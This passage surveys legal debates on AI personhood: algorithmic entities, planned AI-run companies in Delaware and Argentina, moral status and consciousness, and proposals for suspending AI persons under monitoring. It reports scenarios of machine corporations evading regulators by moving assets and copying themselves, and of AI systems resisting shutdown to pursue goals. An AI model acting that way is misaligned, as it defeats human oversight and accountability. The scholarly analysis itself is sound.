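Thomas Grant, who wrote the 2017 critique of electronic persons with Bryson and Diamantis, also co-wrote *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that year with Bayern and others, as a guide for lawyers, entrepreneurs and regulators. The two positions are compatible because a person can believe that a legal route exists and still think it dangerous.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that software could control most types of company in most countries, and that such companies would do best in crime, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. He doubted that governments could stop them. American states often do not know who controls the companies they register, and they compete for registrations, so a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to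 another.

LoPucki's argument does not depend on the ownerless LLC, because a human can remain a member on paper and do whatever the software decides. An outsider would struggle to tell such a company from an ordinary one, and a judge who rejected Bayern's last step would not prevent this arrangement.

### Machine corporations

By 2026 legislators were openly considering such companies. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered, has a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". An AI agent would be its legally recognised manager. According to Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026), the company could sign contracts, own property and be a defendant in court, and would operate in a test scheme under state supervision. In October James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee in Congress, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan,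 according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported in November that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly, and that it would exempt many records submitted to regulators from public disclosure.

Argentina's government has gone further. President Javier Milei submitted a bill for AI-operated companies in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Lanzi (2026) reported in La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina* that the deregulation ministry gave details of these "automated companies" in June and that specialists warned of possible consequences. The bill offers limited liability and tax advantages, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall'AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026).

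Human shareholders would be optional in Argentina's planned AI-run companies. However, legal analyses cited in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) find that even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The plan therefore keeps some of the human backing that Nevejans thought indispensable, even though the government wants companies without a human boss.

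Hoel and Aguirre oppose all such companies, which they call machine corporations. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, a summary of their paper, Hoel (2026) argued that an AI running a company would inherit the rights that companies have built up over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Strictly, the company would hold those rights and the AI would exercise them, as a human manager does now, but the distinction makes little practical difference if the company has no human owners. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but those prohibitions might not apply, because the legal person would be a company.

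The two also argue that such companies would be hard to punish. As Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, a machine corporation that broke the law would face a fine or dissolution at worst. It could therefore break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. The managers of an ordinary company can make the same calculation, but they also risk prison. How much this difference matters depends on how often prosecutors charge individual managers.

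Dissolution looks like a more serious threat. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments create companies and can dissolve them at their discretion, so an AI-run company would already have an off-switch. Hoel and Aguirre's main scenario responds to this kind of reassurance. They imagine thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands and trading in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one of them, the group challenges the decision in court, moves assets to sister companies and forms new ones.

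Human owners already hide money in networks of shell companies, and they can split a business into many companies with little money in each, as in Zucca's model. Software could do both faster and more cheaply. Dissolving a company also does not delete the software that ran it, which can start again under another name. Shutting down the company therefore stops the AI only if regulators can also find the software and the computers it runs on.

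Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They would also register AI agents, link each one to a human supervisor, and ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, so that courts could establish why a company acted as it did. Under a narrower rule in force in California since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. This rule helps victims who have found a defendant, but not those harmed by a company that no human controls.

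Requiring an accountable human is effective only to the extent that the person has actual control. Argentina's representative might only sign documents that the software has prepared. Markovic says that Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human, or how far one country can restrict companies formed in another.

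## Whether an AI's moral status should decide its legal status

The 2017 proposal did not depend on whether robots are conscious. As Nevejans noted, campaigners who want legal personality for animals argue that some animals are conscious and can suffer, whereas the Legal Affairs Committee wanted only to make robots liable for what they do.

Academics took up the moral question anyway. The third main argument for legal personality is that some future machines will deserve it. If a machine had moral status, it might be entitled to legal protection even if that inconvenienced everyone else.

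Nevejans thought that rights for a robot were absurd, since nobody would buy a care robot that could demand a salary when they could employ a human. That is a good reason not to give such rights to a tool, but it assumes that the robot is only a tool. If people could wrong the robot, a buyer's inconvenience would be a weak reason to deny it rights.

She also warned that treating a non-living, non-conscious thing as a person would probably demote humans to the rank of machines. She gave no evidence, and centuries of legal personality for companies have not had that effect. But a robot that looks and talks like a human might weaken the distinction between people and things more than a company does.

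Elsewhere in the study, while discussing a recital about self-aware robots, Nevejans conceded that accepting a machine as a conscious being would oblige people to respect its basic rights. She therefore wanted strict regulation of any research that might make robots conscious. Her case against robot rights depends on robots not being conscious and on people preventing them from becoming conscious.

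### The case that legal personality is morally unnecessary

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant developed a similar position more fully. They started from three purposes that they attributed to any human legal system:

1. It furthers the material interests of the legal persons it recognises.
2. It enforces sufficiently weighty moral rights and obligations as legal ones.
3. If equally weighty moral rights of humans and of some other kind of entity conflict, it gives preference to the humans.

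They admitted that the third purpose is speciesism, a preference for one's own species, but thought it a mild kind. They also accepted that if robots had moral rights, or were about to acquire them, giving them some legal rights would serve the law's purposes. But they offered several reasons why lawmakers need not grant them.

Scholars disagree about what gives an entity moral rights. Consciousness is a common answer, but Bryson and her colleagues complained that scholars use the word for several unrelated things. The literature on AI personhood has the same problem with "sentience", which usually means the capacity to feel. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, the former American judge Katherine Forrest defined it for AI as self-awareness combined with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A machine could meet her definition without being able to suffer. Bryson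 and her colleagues thought that the robots of 2017 failed any plausible test.

They also argued that nobody has to build a machine with moral rights. Governments could ban human-like AI, as with human cloning, or permit it only as small-scale, "artisanal" work and keep it out of commerce. Even if such machines existed, lawmakers would still have to check whether giving them legal rights would conflict with the rights of existing legal persons.

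The three concluded that the law should ensure purely synthetic entities "never become persons, either in law or fact", but their premises support a weaker conclusion. Suppose a company builds a robot that can suffer, and its owner torments it for fun. The robot's interest in avoiding torment outweighs the owner's amusement, so the preference for humans does not apply. The second purpose then requires the law to protect the robot.

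The law can protect something without making it a legal person. Animals are property, yet laws against cruelty protect them. A robot could have the same protection, and the "never in law" position would still hold for any machine whose moral claims went no further than an animal's. But if a robot had a moral right not to be somebody's property, an anti-cruelty law would not be enough. Permanently refusing it legal personality would then contradict the purpose of enforcing weighty moral rights, unless granting it conflicted with an equally weighty human right.

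"Never" is therefore justified only if nobody ever builds such a machine. The three established that lawmakers had no moral reason to create electronic persons in 2017, and that they have good reason to prevent the question from arising.

### What could give a machine moral standing

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon replied to the early critics in 2020. He agreed that existing robots should not be moral or legal persons, but argued that robots should become both once their rationality, autonomy and social relations were comparable to those of humans. He reasoned that if those capacities matter in a human, it is arbitrary to ignore them in a machine. This argument does not settle whether a machine that reasons as well as a human but may feel nothing should be a person.

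David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology who wrote *Robot Rights* (2018), rejected the search for a capacity that gives a being moral status. He argued that nobody can look inside another mind to check for such a capacity, and that in practice people decide who counts morally through the relationships they form. On this view, a robot's moral status depends on how people encounter and respond to it.

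Gunkel is right that people rarely settle metaphysical questions before they treat someone decently. But people also become attached to things that cannot benefit from it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, invoked the "android fallacy", the temptation to treat any system that behaves socially as a moral agent. People attribute feelings to machines that have eyes, voices or names. If attachment were enough, a manufacturer could give its products moral standing by adding these features.

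Pasquale, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk took the opposite view to Gordon's. Drawing on phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience), they argued that machines are not the kind of thing to which anyone can grant or deny rights. If so, no improvement in a machine's abilities would make it eligible for rights.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that two "moral powers" matter about as much as sentience for personhood. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise one's own idea of a good life. Researchers could study these powers partly through a system's behaviour, which is an advantage over consciousness as a criterion. It is still an open question whether AI systems can revise their idea of a good life in the right way.

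This disagreement matters for any policy of avoiding the problem, because building a machine without consciousness avoids making a person only if consciousness is necessary for personhood.

### Whether people can decline to build a person

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's proposal to avoid certain machines requires a way to identify them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that there will be one. In *Full Rights Dilemma* (2023), he calls an AI's personhood "debatable" if it is reasonable to think the AI might be a person and also reasonable to think it might fall far short. People who give such a system full rights may sacrifice human interests for an object, but if they refuse, they may be enslaving or killing a person.

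Some researchers estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious by applying many theories of consciousness to it and combining the results. According to Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the latest modelling of this kind yields anything from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. A ban on conscious machines would be hard to enforce with a test that imprecise, and a developer could break the ban without knowing.

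Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have suggested a stricter rule: avoid building systems of debatable moral status as well. This protects against accidents but could also rule out many useful systems.

Hoel wants developers to solve the problem by building "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning systems designed so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to them. His model is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with a stored output. Even if such a table were large enough to converse intelligently, it would only find an entry and read it out, so theories that tie consciousness to a system's internal activity would have almost nothing to apply to. The remaining theories are based only on behaviour, and Hoel considers them unfalsifiable, trivial or absurd.

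Nobody could build a lookup table that large, so Hoel suggests altering existing neural networks to make them more like one. He would also break up whatever might unify a system's experience, and design networks that don't meet the conditions for consciousness in the most popular theories. These changes would reduce the potential for consciousness but not prove its absence, and the systems would have to remain useful enough for companies to adopt. Hoel expects many developers to accept the changes as a precaution, including some who would never admit that their models might be conscious.

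His reasons concern both machines and humans. He regards consciousness as the main ground of moral status, so he thinks AI that provably lacked it could not be an end in itself and could have no claim to a natural person's rights. He also cites his paper with Aguirre for the claim that granting such rights would quickly disempower humans. That would be a strong reason not to build conscious machines. If they already existed, it would show only that their rights conflicted with human safety, and lawmakers would still have to decide what to do.

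### Persons the law creates and persons it recognises

Much of the debate treats legal personality as a matter of degree, so that a robot might start with a limited form and later gain a fuller one. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes political rights.

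Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that juristic persons, which they call fictional persons, differ in kind from natural persons. The law creates a fictional person, such as a company, because it is useful, and legislators choose its rights. The state can dissolve it, and giving it more rights never makes it a natural person. Natural persons exist before the law recognises them and have fundamental rights that no state may revoke.

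The electronic person in option (f) was plainly the same kind of legal person as a company, because Parliament wanted to create it for a purpose. Creating it would therefore not have helped a robot that had moral status, since a legislature could abolish electronic personhood whenever it stopped being useful.

Alexander and colleagues think that the law should eventually recognise some advanced AI systems as natural persons, though they would leave the chatbots of 2025 as objects. Unusually, they base their case on the coherence of the law and make no assumption about whether AI can suffer. People may one day want to marry companion robots, leave them money or free them from ownership, and the law allows none of this with an object. They argue that the law would become contradictory if courts improvised an answer in each case and countries reached different answers.

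A legislature could avoid much of this incoherence without giving any robot legal recognition. It could pass a statute under which marriages to machines are void and gifts to them fail. People might find the statute harsh, but it would be clear and consistent. The coherence argument is persuasive only if such a law would wrong the robot or the person who loves it, and whether it would is the moral question that Alexander and colleagues wanted to avoid.

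They also reject compromises between object and person. They cite slavery as a warning, because the law treated enslaved people as persons for some purposes and as property for others. Schwitzgebel is more open to compromise. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he considers giving a system rights in proportion to the probability that it is a person, but shows why this fails. If a court thought the probability was 15%, it would impose 15% of the normal penalty on someone who cheated the system out of €100. Even if the normal penalty were €600, the cheat would pay only €90 and keep €10.

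He finds "patchy rights" more workable. An AI might have full protection against robbery and murder but no right to privacy, or full freedom of speech but no right to reproduce. Children show that a person can lack many legal rights without making the law incoherent. But nobody may own a child, and patchy rights that still let people own the AI would be much closer to the case Alexander and colleagues fear.

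### Rights and the off-switch

Several prominent figures, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, oppose rights for AI because they want humans to be able to shut down a dangerous system. The state can already shut down an AI-run company by dissolving it. Shutting down an AI with the legal status of a natural person would be harder, because natural persons have something like a right to life.

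In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence and distinguish two ways of stopping such a system. Deleting it would destroy it, but suspending it while keeping a complete copy of its model and current state would let it resume exactly where it stopped. Suspension therefore restricts its liberty but not its right to exist.

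States often restrict human liberty for public safety, through quarantine, pre-trial detention and compulsory psychiatric care. American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing that person's interest, the government's interest and the risk of a mistaken decision. A suspended AI would lose less than a human detainee, because it would not age or experience the wait. Alexander and Simon conclude that courts could allow suspension in almost every case that matters for safety.

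They sketch a procedure in which a trusted AI system that was not a person would monitor other AI systems and immediately suspend any that met published risk criteria. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart a suspended system, and an agent the system had chosen in advance could speak for it. The board would review the case at regular intervals, and the government might have to justify each extension of the suspension. Permanent deletion would count as a death penalty.

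The argument refutes the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal, but its scope is limited. Alexander and Simon would require an AI person to be inclined to follow moral principles, and they say a system that could not be made to do so would probably not qualify. The most dangerous systems would then be objects, which humans could switch off anyway. Alexander and Simon also accept that a permanent suspension amounts to deletion. If nobody found a way to make a suspended system safe, the board would face the same choice at every review. Retraining the system might make it safe, but could change it so much that the treatment resembled brainwashing.

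A legal right to switch a system off is also of little help if the system resists. Alexander and Simon suggest that a credible promise to restart it would give it less reason to resist. Hoel would remove that reason altogether, because a machine with a justified belief that it was not conscious would have no welfare of its own to defend. But a machine pursuing a goal it cannot reach while switched off has a reason to stay on whether or not it feels anything. Hoel acknowledges part of this in a footnote, allowing that such a system might resist for the sake of a greater good.

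### Who decides

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, distinguishes instrumental reasons for legal personality, such as convenience, from inherent ones, which concern moral worth. He thinks neither kind is yet sufficient for AI. In his view, most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but none has to, and none should for now. He is also concerned about whether humans will still decide who counts as a legal person if machines can be one too.

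He leaves open the possibility of future recognition, writing that if machines one day showed sustained consciousness, self-awareness and moral responsibility, refusing to recognise them might reflect human insecurity more than the machines themselves. A system of debatable moral status might never meet that demanding standard, even if it were conscious.

Alexander and colleagues describe the state as recognising a fact when it recognises a natural person, which seems to leave lawmakers nothing to decide. Chesterman regards the history of personhood as a series of political achievements. The two positions are closer in practice than this suggests, because Alexander and Simon also let lawmakers choose the criteria and the tests.

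Courts have so far been reluctant to let moral claims decide legal status. Chesterman recounts the litigation over Tommy and Kiko, two chimpanzees whose lawyers asked New York courts to release them, arguing that the animals were autonomous and self-aware. The courts acknowledged the chimpanzees' intelligence but refused, reasoning that having rights requires having duties. Critics replied that infants are persons even though they have no duties. Unlike the chimpanzees, the electronic person discussed in 2017 would have had a legal duty but no moral claim.

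Some American legislatures have tried to settle the matter in advance. Idaho enacted the country's first law against AI personhood in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and Utah followed in 2024. Idaho's law also denies legal personality to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's also excludes land, plants, the weather and atmospheric gases. Lawmakers in a dozen states have introduced bills to deny AI personhood, according to a blog post, *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons*.

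The legislative history of the Idaho and Utah laws suggests that their supporters wanted only members of *Homo sapiens* to be legal persons, because they thought that anything else would dilute human rights. These legislators made species a requirement for legal personhood, whereas Bryson, Diamantis and Grant used it to break ties between equally weighty rights. Under the legislators' approach, a machine's capacity to suffer would make no difference to its legal status. They did not apply the requirement consistently, since companies remain legal persons in both states.

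The Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026 with the support of a wide range of organisations. Under the declaration, as quoted in *Artificial Persons*, AI systems must not receive legal personality and "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". The second demand implies that a machine could deserve personhood. Like the conclusion of Bryson and her colleagues, the declaration is consistent only as long as developers comply with that demand.

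A survey published in 2021, before these laws, suggests that most Americans would agree with them. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults about legal personality for nine groups, including animals, companies and people in the far future. Only about a third would grant it to sentient AI in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group.

People who work on AI are also divided. In the survey behind *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 42% of practitioners strongly rejected the claim that AI models will ever require protections like human rights. Another 17% rejected it less strongly, 21% were neutral, and about a fifth gave other answers. These results and Martínez and Winter's do not show a trend, because Martínez and Winter told people to assume that the AI could feel, while the practitioners were partly predicting whether it ever will.
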